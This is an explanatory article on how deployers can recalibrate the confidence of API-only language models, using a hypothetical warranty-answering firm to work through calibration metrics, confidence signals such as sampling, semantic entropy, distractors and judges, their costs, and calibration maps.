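# Recalibrating black-box language models without access to their weights

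## What does it mean to recalibrate a language model from the outside?

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Many organisations that build products on these models did not train them and don't have copies of them. They send text to another company's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. We call the organisation that builds the product the *deployer*, and the company that trains the model and runs the API the *provider*.

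A language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so a deployer needs to estimate how often the answers are wrong, and on which questions. The model can state its own confidence, for instance as a percentage after each answer, but these percentages are often too high. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can train it further until the percentages improve. A deployer without the weights has to recalibrate the model from the outside, which means building an *outside layer* of everything it adds around the model to estimate, correct or limit errors.

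An imaginary firm sells household appliances and answers warranty questions with a model it reaches through an API. A customer asks whether the warranty covers a dishwasher pump that failed in its third year, and the model answers from the warranty terms in its prompt. The firm has kept 1,000 past questions, and its staff have checked the model's answer to each one, finding 710 right and 290 wrong.

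### Levels of access

How the firm can use those 1,000 answers depends partly on what else it can see. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of access. With *white-box* access, a developer runs the model on its own machines and can read the weights and the internal activity behind each answer. *Gray-box* access provides only a few selected signals, typically the probability that the model assigned to each token it produced. With *black-box* access, a deployer sees only text, but can still ask the same question several times and compare the replies, or ask the model to rate its own answer.

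A deployer never has the first level of access. The provider decides whether it has the second, and *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) observes that providers increasingly hide token probabilities in recent closed models. The warranty firm should plan to work with only the model's text.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

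$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

*Overconfidence* is the failure in which confidence runs above the frequency of being right. Underconfidence is the reverse.

A *reliability diagram* shows both. The firm sorts its checked answers into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that were right on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Suppose the warranty model gave 600 answers 95% confidence, of which 510 were right, and the other 400 answers 70% confidence, of which 200 were right. The first point is then at 95% confidence and 85% accuracy, 10 percentage points below the diagonal. The second is at 70% confidence and 50% accuracy, 20 percentage points below it. The plot doesn't show how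 many answers each point represents, as Guo and colleagues warn, so the counts belong beside it.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence is the same for every answer, users can't tell from it which answers to distrust.

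Some current models are overconfident and others are underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a quiz on reading charts and tables, with 102 graded answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro's average confidence was 97.8%, but it was right 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy with an average confidence of 89.3%. The quiz has 34 underlying questions, and comparing averages is a crude test. Still, two leading models with average confidence near 98% differed considerably in accuracy, and a deployer could not have detected this without an answer key.

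The firm has to measure the model's calibration itself, because providers' own documents are little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

### Three measures that can disagree

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the reliability diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

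$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. For the firm, this comes to 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

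$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and stating 50% confidence in every answer scores 0.25. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions through commercial APIs and asked for a probability with each answer. Scores ran from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

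*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures *discrimination*, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The firm can see how these come apart by scoring three sets of confidence figures for the same 1,000 answers.

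| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own 95% and 70% | 0.14 | 0.199 | 0.70 |
| 71% on every answer | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| 85% in place of 95%, 50% in place of 70% | 0 | 0.177 | 0.70 |

The middle row assigns 71% confidence to every answer. This matches the overall accuracy, so ECE is zero, but the firm can't use the scores to tell which answers are more likely to be right. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. The first and third rows therefore have the same AUROC, although one set of scores is badly inflated and the other is well calibrated.

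The Brier score responds to both faults. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, which for the model's own figures gives 0.022 − 0.029 + 0.206 = 0.199. The calibration term (0.022) is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The resolution term (0.029) measures how far the accuracy of the two groups (85% and 50%) departs from the overall 71%. The uncertainty term (0.206) depends only on the mix of right and wrong answers, so no confidence score can change it. Relabelling the two groups with their actual accuracies removes the calibration term, but increasing resolution requires a signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

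Real models show the same split between ranking and calibration, sometimes to an extreme. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to solve, and give a probability for each. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, the average probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with a limited budget could have used the ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not as estimates of the chance of success. The AUROC is a loose estimate,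 because there were only nine successes and some of them shared a proof strategy, but the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

Hayes and colleagues examined the confidence that seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, stated in 1,953 answers. A standard correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.299 to 0.034, so the corrected confidence closely matched accuracy on average. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.610, not much better than guessing.

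### Two meanings of "recalibrate"

Whether that poor ranking matters depends on what the deployer wants, and the word "recalibrate" covers two different aims.

Recalibrating a language model from the outside can mean correcting the probability attached to each answer. A firm needs accurate probabilities whenever it weighs costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs the firm €40 on average, and having an employee check an answer, and fix it if necessary, costs €5. Checking saves money on average whenever the chance of error exceeds 5/40, or 12.5%. An answer marked 95% has a stated 5% chance of error, so the firm would send the answer out unchecked. But if 15% of such answers are actually wrong, the firm should check them.

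The other aim is to limit how often the delivered output is wrong. A manager may require that at most 5% of the answers reaching customers are wrong, without caring about the odds on any one answer. This takes a score, which need not be a probability, that ranks answers reasonably well, and a sound rule for choosing the cutoff below which answers are withheld.

*Probability correction* serves the first aim. It uses checked answers to fit a function that converts raw confidence into an observed frequency of correct answers, such as 95% into 85%. *Conformal prediction* and *selective prediction* serve the second aim. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a *prediction set*, a list of candidate answers built to contain a correct one with a probability the deployer chooses, such as 90%. With selective prediction, the system answers only when its score clears a threshold, and otherwise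 declines or hands the question to a person.

If the firm let through only the answers marked 95%, its *answer rate*, the share of questions the system answers, would be 60%. Its *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers, would be 15% instead of 29%. Much of the literature, including *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), calls the answer rate "coverage", but in conformal prediction that word means the share of questions whose prediction set contains a correct answer. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the classical ways of setting a confidence threshold do not generally control the error rate among accepted answers; that takes a further calibration step.

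### The calibration set, and what it assumes

All of these tools require a *calibration set*, a group of questions with checked answers that the deployer uses to fit a correction or a threshold. Each entry needs a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong. The warranty firm can use its 1,000 questions if it has not used them for anything else. If staff rewrote the prompt until the model handled those questions well, the error rate on them will be lower than on new questions.

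A thousand answers also give imprecise estimates, especially for small groups. The overall accuracy of 71% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The margin is about 5 points for the 400 answers marked 70%, and it would exceed 20 for a group of 20 questions about microwave ovens. Using several tools together splits the data further. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applies all three to the same exam-style questions, and in each run uses a quarter of them to correct the probabilities, a quarter for the conformal step and half to test the result. The same split would divide the firm's data into sets of 250, 250 and 500.

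The usual assumption that lets the firm draw conclusions about the next customer's question from the 1,000 past ones is *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 1,001 questions was equally probable. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, identify exchangeability as the fundamental property that conformal prediction requires. Exchangeable cases need not be independent, since cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each deal changes the odds for the next.

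*Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases a layer was calibrated on and those it handles in use. The provider can cause it by replacing the model behind the API, so that familiar questions get answers from a system the firm has never checked. Customers can also cause it by asking new kinds of questions. If the firm starts selling electric bicycles, people will ask about battery wear, and an 85% measured on dishwashers and ovens is no evidence about those answers.

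## Which signs of confidence can be read through an API?

Every entry in the calibration set needs a confidence score, which the deployer can compute only from what the API returns. Some APIs used to return the probability of each token along with the text. As of the end of 2026, the strongest models mostly return only text, and deployers can no longer control how the provider samples it.

### What providers still expose

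A *log probability*, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token. A logprob of −0.05 means a probability of about 95%. *Sampling parameters* control how the system picks each token. *Temperature* controls how strongly the system favors probable tokens. At zero it always picks the most probable one, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. The top_p and top_k settings exclude the least probable tokens. A deployer who wants varied answers to one question would normally raise the temperature.

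OpenAI ties both kinds of access to *reasoning effort*, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, temperature, top_p and logprobs work only when the effort is "none", that model's default, and cause an error otherwise. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps the rule for the next family, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so their users can't get logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still have it, but deployers must turn off reasoning to read token probabilities from them, which may well make the answers worse.

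Google went from offering logprobs to withdrawing them in about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer later reported in a forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests that had worked until that day had started failing. After Gemini 3.6 Flash came out in July 2026, J_Kvt asked whether the missing logprobs were a bug and was told that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). LossFunctionary got a similar answer about Google's newer programming interface (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). Google's migration instructions for Gemini 4 don't mention logprobs, so a deployer should plan without them.

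Google also deprecated the sampling parameters temperature, top_p and top_k on 21 July 2026. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any custom values. For a deployer this is worse than an error, because code that raises the temperature to get varied samples still runs, but the setting has no effect. For Gemini 4, Google tells developers to remove these parameters and any candidate_count above 1, which was used to get several answers from one request. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic also tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and top_k, and the model's reasoning is always on.

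A deployer can still send the same question ten times and compare the replies. But the provider now decides how varied those replies are.

### Confidence that the model states

The cheapest signal is a confidence rating that the model writes after its answer. The deployer prompts the model for either a percentage or a choice from a scale of words, such as "very low" to "very high", and then converts the words to numbers.

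This idea predates the restrictions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) recount that researchers in 2023 found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained for chat, but that others in 2024 found it still too high. On recent models, stated confidence also only weakly separates correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.610 in Hayes and colleagues' test.

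Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolated one cause of the overconfidence, which is that models report more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on questions from MMLU, a four-choice exam across 57 subjects. For each question, they asked the model how confident it was that each option was correct, presenting the option once as the model's own earlier reply and once as something the user had written. Confidence in the "own" answer was on average 18 percentage points higher when the models gave percentages, and 27 points higher when they chose from the scale of words. The effect on percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

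A deployer can use this with any API. Once the warranty model has answered, the firm opens a new conversation, puts the question and the answer in the user's message, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. In the experiment, presenting the answer as the user's lowered ECE by 0.18 on average when confidence was given as a percentage and by 0.26 when it was given in words.

The firm should not expect the same improvement, because the result depends on how many of the rated answers are right. Three of every four options in the experiment were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option brings average confidence closer to the share that were right. The warranty model is right 71% of the time. If its stated confidence averaged 80% and the new framing lowered that by 18 points, it would go from 9 points too high to 9 points too low. The framing improves discrimination only if it lowers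 confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones, and a fall in ECE can't show that. The firm can find out by trying both framings on its checked answers.

Stated confidence values most often fail because they cluster together. If a model writes 95% after most of its answers, the deployer can hardly use those values to rank the answers by how likely they are to be correct.

### Agreement among repeated samples

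Asking the same question repeatedly gives a confidence signal that doesn't depend on the model rating itself. The firm sends the dishwasher question ten times, each time in a new conversation. Suppose the model answers seven times that the warranty covers the pump, twice that it doesn't, and once that it depends on whether the customer registered the machine. The firm delivers the majority answer with an agreement score of 0.7. It could also use the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, here 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Both scores assume that the model's answers vary more when it is guessing than when it knows the answer.

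Ten samples measure agreement only roughly. If the model would give an answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer's share of ten samples has a 95% margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Fifteen samples reduce that to about 23.

In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) used agreement among 15 samples per question as a baseline for their own method, with 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, agreement barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.51 to 0.53 on the four datasets for which they report it, while the model's token probabilities scored 0.54 to 0.70. The average ECE of agreement across all seven datasets was 0.26.

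The scores on the MSciNLI dataset show what went wrong. The task is to classify how two sentences from a scientific paper relate to each other. Agreement's ECE and Brier score were both 0.401 on this dataset. When every answer gets 100% confidence, both measures equal the error rate. So Qwen3 8B almost certainly gave the same label in nearly all 15 samples on nearly every question, and about 40% of those labels were wrong.

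Methods based on repeated sampling all typically fail when the model makes the same error consistently. Suppose each sample independently has probability $q$ of giving one particular wrong answer. All ten samples then agree on that answer with probability $q^{10}$. For $q = 0.7$ this is about 3%, so sampling nearly always exposes some disagreement. For $q = 0.95$ it is about 60%, so the firm will see a unanimous wrong answer more often than not. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of how often the model repeats an answer, but that rate can be high for a false answer. For example, if the warranty terms in the prompt are out of date, the model can give the customer the same wrong information every time.

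Agreement did better on questions where wrong answers could vary more. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement had an ECE of 0.049, compared with 0.232 for its token probabilities. A likely reason is that different slips in the working lead to different wrong answers. Wrong answers can't vary as much on a warranty question with two or three possible answers.

Jawad and Caragea also tested agreement on two models behind APIs, where it did hardly better than token probabilities. The average ECE over three datasets was 0.199 with agreement and 0.206 with token probabilities for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.175 with either method for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most deployers no longer use these models, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026. Deployers have to measure how much the samples of today's reasoning models vary.

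### Semantic entropy

Agreement is easy to count when the answers are labels. With free text, ten replies can give the same answer in ten different wordings, and a program that compares the exact text would find no agreement. *Semantic entropy* solves this by grouping the replies by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

The deployer first collects the samples. A language model then compares them in pairs and judges whether each reply implies the other. Two replies belong in the same cluster only if the implication holds in both directions. "The pump is covered" and "Yes, the warranty includes the pump" go together. "The pump is covered, but you pay for labour" implies that the pump is covered, but the reverse doesn't hold, so this reply starts a cluster of its own. Finally the deployer computes the entropy over the clusters,

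$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cluster $c$. Researchers with token probabilities can weight each reply by its probability. With text alone, the deployer counts replies.

Suppose the firm's ten replies fall into clusters of six, three and one. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90.$$

For ten replies, entropy ranges from 0 if they all have the same meaning to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if each has a different meaning. Entropy can also distinguish cases with the same majority share. If the clusters had sizes six, one, one, one and one, the majority share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23 because the four minority replies also differ in meaning from one another.

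Higher entropy means lower confidence. The deployer can rank answers by entropy directly but, because entropy isn't a probability, has to map it to the frequency of right answers before quoting confidence as a percentage.

When the possible answers are fixed labels, each label is already a cluster, so semantic entropy reduces to the entropy of the labels. In Jawad and Caragea's experiments on this case, entropy over 15 samples from Qwen3 8B had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53, matching simple agreement to within a tenth of a point on all four datasets. That would be expected if the samples almost never disagreed. The average ECE for entropy was 0.25 on both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. These results don't show how well the method works on long free-text answers, where a model has more ways to contradict itself. But clustering can't help with a consistent error, because ten paraphrases of one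 false statement form a single cluster with an entropy of zero.

Clustering also introduces errors. If the judging model treats "covered for three years" and "covered until the end of the second year" as equivalent, it hides a real disagreement. If it separates replies over differences that don't matter to the customer, it raises the entropy of good answers. The firm can limit both errors by clustering on the part that matters, such as a one-line verdict requested at the end of each reply.

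### Stability under rewording and distraction

Sending the same request repeatedly shows only how much a model's answers vary by chance. A deployer can get more variation at the same temperature by changing the question.

The mildest change to a prompt is a paraphrase. SPUQ, a method from 2024, rewords the prompt, varies the temperature and combines the answers into a confidence score. Users of the newest models can still do the rewording. Jawad and Caragea tested SPUQ on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. With Llama 3.1 8B, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.127, no better than the 0.126 from the model's token probabilities. With Qwen3 8B, SPUQ had the lower error, 0.115 against 0.164 for token probabilities.

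CaliDist, their own method, pushes harder, by testing whether the model keeps its answer when the prompt argues for a different one. The deployer first records the answer $\hat{y}$ and its confidence $p$. Then, for each possible answer that the model did not choose, it sends the question again with a *distractor* that favours that answer. The distractor can be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims the answer is…"), a question ("Do you think the answer could be…?") or a misleading sentence inserted into the material itself. With $k$ distractors, let $\tilde{y}_j$ be the answer under distractor $j$ and $p'_j$ its confidence. CaliDist computes two quantities:

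$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_j \neq \hat{y}]\; p'_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p'_j\Bigr|.$$

The first, $\mu$, is large when the model often changes its answer and is confident in the new one. The second, $\delta$, is the change in average confidence. They combine into a reliability score $(1-\mu)/(\delta+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

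In the dishwasher question, for example, the possible answers are "covered", "not covered" and "depends on registration". The model answers "covered" with 95% confidence. A distractor for "not covered" makes it switch, at 80%. With a distractor for "depends on registration", it still answers "covered", at 90%. Then $\mu = 0.80/2 = 0.40$ and $\delta = |0.95 - 0.85| = 0.10$, which gives a reliability score of 6. If the model had kept its answer both times, at 95% and 93%, then $\mu$ would be 0, $\delta$ would be 0.01 and the score would be 100.

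CaliDist rescales this score to between 0 and 10, then uses an S-shaped function to convert it to a factor between 0 and 1. It multiplies $p$ by this factor to get the final confidence. Fitting the function requires a set of checked answers, and Jawad and Caragea used 200 per dataset.

On Qwen3 8B, the version of CaliDist with assertions reduced the average ECE from 0.263 to 0.038. Most of that reduction comes from the 200 checked answers, and a much simpler correction could have achieved it. On MSciNLI, Qwen3 8B gave its answers nearly 100% confidence and was right about 61% of the time. Assigning 61.4% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.614 × 0.386 = 0.237. CaliDist scored 0.228, only slightly better than this constant forecast, which contains no information about individual answers.

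AUROC is better evidence of whether the distractors help, because multiplying every confidence by the same number doesn't change it. By this measure, CaliDist improved on Qwen3 8B's token probabilities.

| Dataset | Agreement of 15 samples | Token probability | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSciNLI (scientific sentences) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
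| Yahoo Answers (sorting by topic) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| PPDB (paraphrases from Twitter) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

These AUROC figures start from token probabilities, which a deployer may not be able to get. When CaliDist used stated confidence instead, it still roughly halved the average ECE of the two small open models, from 0.180 to about 0.095 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.148 to between 0.063 and 0.080 for Qwen3 8B. It hardly helped the two models behind APIs. Depending on the type of distractor, average ECE went from 0.119 to between 0.109 and 0.122 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.127 to between 0.123 and 0.130 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With token probabilities, CaliDist had reduced ECE for both from about 0.2 to 0.05 or less.

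One limitation of CaliDist is that it multiplies confidence by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can't correct underconfidence. On HellaSwag, a test of completing a passage, Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.226, and CaliDist left it at 0.226 with every type of distractor. The other scores in the same test imply that the model was right about 90% of the time but stated less than 70% confidence on average.

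ContractNLI, a benchmark about understanding contracts, is close to the warranty firm's own work. On it, CaliDist with stated confidence reduced Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 0.298 to 0.046. But the Brier score after the correction was 0.233, not far below the 0.25 that comes from always giving 50% confidence. The corrected confidences were about right on average but were little help in deciding which readings of a contract to trust.

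Confidence scores based on distractors can be too high or too low. The score stays high when a model repeats a false answer despite every distractor. If the model instead accepts whatever an assertive user says, it also abandons correct answers, and the score then measures its compliance. All of Jawad and Caragea's tasks also came with a fixed list of possible answers. For an open question, the deployer would first have to write plausible alternatives, and weak ones would make almost any answer look stable.

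### Scoring by another model

Every signal so far comes from the model that gave the answer. A deployer can instead ask something else to assess it.

A *judge* is a second language model that reads the question, the answer and any source material, and returns a verdict or a probability. Because it receives the answer as somebody else's work, it should avoid the extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when models rated their own replies. A judge also needs checking. Google advises developers to compare a judge's results with human judgment, and to have several people apply the judge's instructions independently. If their verdicts differ, the instructions are unclear. The warranty firm can compare a judge's verdicts with those its staff have already given on 1,000 answers.

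A *verifier* is a narrower test of the answer. It can be a program that recalculates a date or looks up a part number in the warranty schedule. It can also be a small model that the deployer trains on checked answers to predict whether a new answer is right, an approach that Jawad and Caragea trace to work from 2024. A program is reliable on the points it checks, but most answers also contain points it doesn't check. A trained model assesses the whole answer, but the checked answers used to train it can't also be used for calibration.

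When a provider hides token probabilities, the deployer can use those of a *surrogate*, an open-weight model run on its own machines. The deployer gives the surrogate the question and the API's answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The resulting score, which researchers call *P(True)*, is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the token "true".

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran an experiment that is nearly a test of surrogates, though that was not their aim, because each open model had to assess answers that the researchers supplied. *Base* models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, did better. P(True) from the base version of Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.043, against 0.318 for the chat version.

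Low calibration error is not enough here either. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.188, no better than stating 25% every time. Its probabilities gave almost no information about which options were right. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE, 0.027, but a Brier score of 0.099, so its probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones. A surrogate is useful to the extent that it can identify right answers in the subject at hand, so a good reliability diagram alone is not enough reason to trust a cheap one.

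The main weakness of all second opinions is that they can share the model's mistakes. Suppose a judge approves 90% of the warranty model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, here (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. If half of the 290 wrong answers come from an error in the warranty terms, which the judge also reads, it approves all 145 of those and 40% of the other 145, for a total of 203. It then rejects only 30% of the wrong answers, and AUROC falls to 0.60. A judge from another provider may share fewer of the model's own errors, but it will still approve answers that repeat an error in the document. The firm would do better to give the judge or verifier an independent source, such as the current warranty database.

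### What the signals cost

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A call with 500 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens therefore costs $0.004 + $0.060 = $0.064, and ten samples cost $0.64. Reasoning tokens are billed as output, so a short visible answer can still be expensive.

The table applies these prices to the warranty question. It assumes a visible answer of 200 tokens, a separate request for a confidence figure with 700 input and 300 output tokens, and a judge call with 700 input and 1,500 output tokens. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

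| Signal | Calls, including the answer | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.064 |
| Confidence stated in the same reply | 1 | $0.065 |
| Confidence asked separately, with the answer shown as the user's | 2 | $0.082 |
| A judge's verdict | 2 | $0.097 |
| Distraction, with three possible answers | 3 | $0.192 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 10 | $0.64 |
| Agreement of 15 samples | 15 | $0.96 |

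Semantic entropy takes as many calls as agreement, plus the calls for clustering. The number of calls for distraction grows with the number of possible answers, since CaliDist needs at least one distractor for each answer the model did not choose. With ten possible answers, it takes at least ten calls, which is two-thirds of the larger of the usual sampling budgets.

Output makes up 94% of the price of each call, so reusing the input saves little when the prompt is short, but it saves more when the prompt is long. If the firm includes 20,000 tokens of warranty terms, they add $0.16 to every call at the full rate, or $1.60 to ten samples. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input cached from an earlier request, so each repeat of the terms costs $0.004.

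The costs differ for other models, but their ranking stays the same. At the $10 and $50 per million tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same call costs $0.08 and ten samples cost $0.80. OpenAI halves the price for requests sent in batches. Batches are better suited to a calibration set than to a live customer who is waiting for the answer.

Drawing ten samples for each of 1,000 live questions would cost the warranty firm $640, about the same as just over a hundred employee checks at €5 each. Sampling is worth that only if it picks out wrong answers better than the cheaper signals do, and on Qwen3 8B it did worse than a single token probability. The firm can test this before it commits by drawing ten samples on each of 250 checked questions, which costs $160. It can also use the same 250 answers to compute an AUROC for stated confidence, for a judge and for distraction.

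## How does a signal become a calibrated probability, and what does the correction leave unchanged?

After choosing a signal, a deployer uses its checked answers to fit a *calibration map*, the function that converts a raw score into a probability. The map doesn't change the model or the answers.

The warranty firm also uses the model for questions about deliveries, and its staff have checked 1,000 of those answers. The model gave 95% confidence to 800 of them, of which 600 (75%) were right, and 70% confidence to the other 200, of which 100 (50%) were right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points in both groups, so the ECE is 0.20.

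### Four maps

*Histogram binning* sorts the scores into bins and replaces every score in bin $B_m$ with the share of right answers there:

$$\theta_m = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} y_i$$

The two stated values in the delivery data already form two bins, so 95% becomes 75% and 70% becomes 50%. When scores take many values, the deployer has to choose the bins, usually with equal widths or equal numbers of answers.

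*Isotonic regression* sets the bins from the data. Among all non-decreasing functions $f$, it picks the one that minimises $\sum_i (f(p_i) - y_i)^2$. It merges neighbouring scores wherever the higher score has the lower accuracy. If answers with 80% confidence were right 65% of the time and answers with 85% confidence only 60%, both would get the same corrected value, between 60% and 65%.

*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

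$$q = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logit turns a probability into log odds, and $\sigma$ does the reverse. The deployer chooses the $a$ and $b$ that minimise the *log loss*, the average over all answers of $-\ln q$ for each right one and $-\ln(1-q)$ for each wrong one. For the deliveries, $a$ is about 0.52 and $b$ about −0.44, which again gives 75% and 50%. The fit is exact because two parameters can match two points, but with more stated values the curve would pass near the observed accuracies without going through all of them.

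*Temperature scaling* keeps only the slope: $q = \sigma(\text{logit}(p)/T)$. The deployer applies it to scores already recorded, so it is unrelated to the API's temperature setting. A $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. The best value for the deliveries is about 2.75, which turns 95% into 74% and 70% into 58%. Half of the answers rated at 70% are wrong, so 58% is still 8 points too high. No value of $T$ can bring a confidence above 50% down to 50% or lower, so temperature scaling can't fully correct the confidence of these answers.

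All four maps work on a stated percentage or an agreement rate. The original temperature scaling divides the model's raw score for every possible class by $T$, which a deployer can't do without token probabilities, but the version above needs only the percentage or rate. Both formulas that use log odds fail at 0% and 100%, where log odds are infinite. Ten matching samples out of ten give exactly 100%, so the deployer has to cap the score. The choice of cap matters because 99% gives log odds of 4.6, while 99.9999% gives 13.8.

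Binning and isotonic regression can also use semantic entropy, because they only need a score that ranks the answers. Platt scaling can use the entropy directly in place of the log odds, with a negative slope.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the four maps on five open models and three question sets. It uses three signals: how confident an answer's wording sounds, token probability, and agreement among 20 samples. The table gives the paper's averages for a variant of ECE that treats each confidence as a spread of values.

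| Map | Wording | Token probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.267 |
| Platt scaling | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Histogram binning | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.080 |

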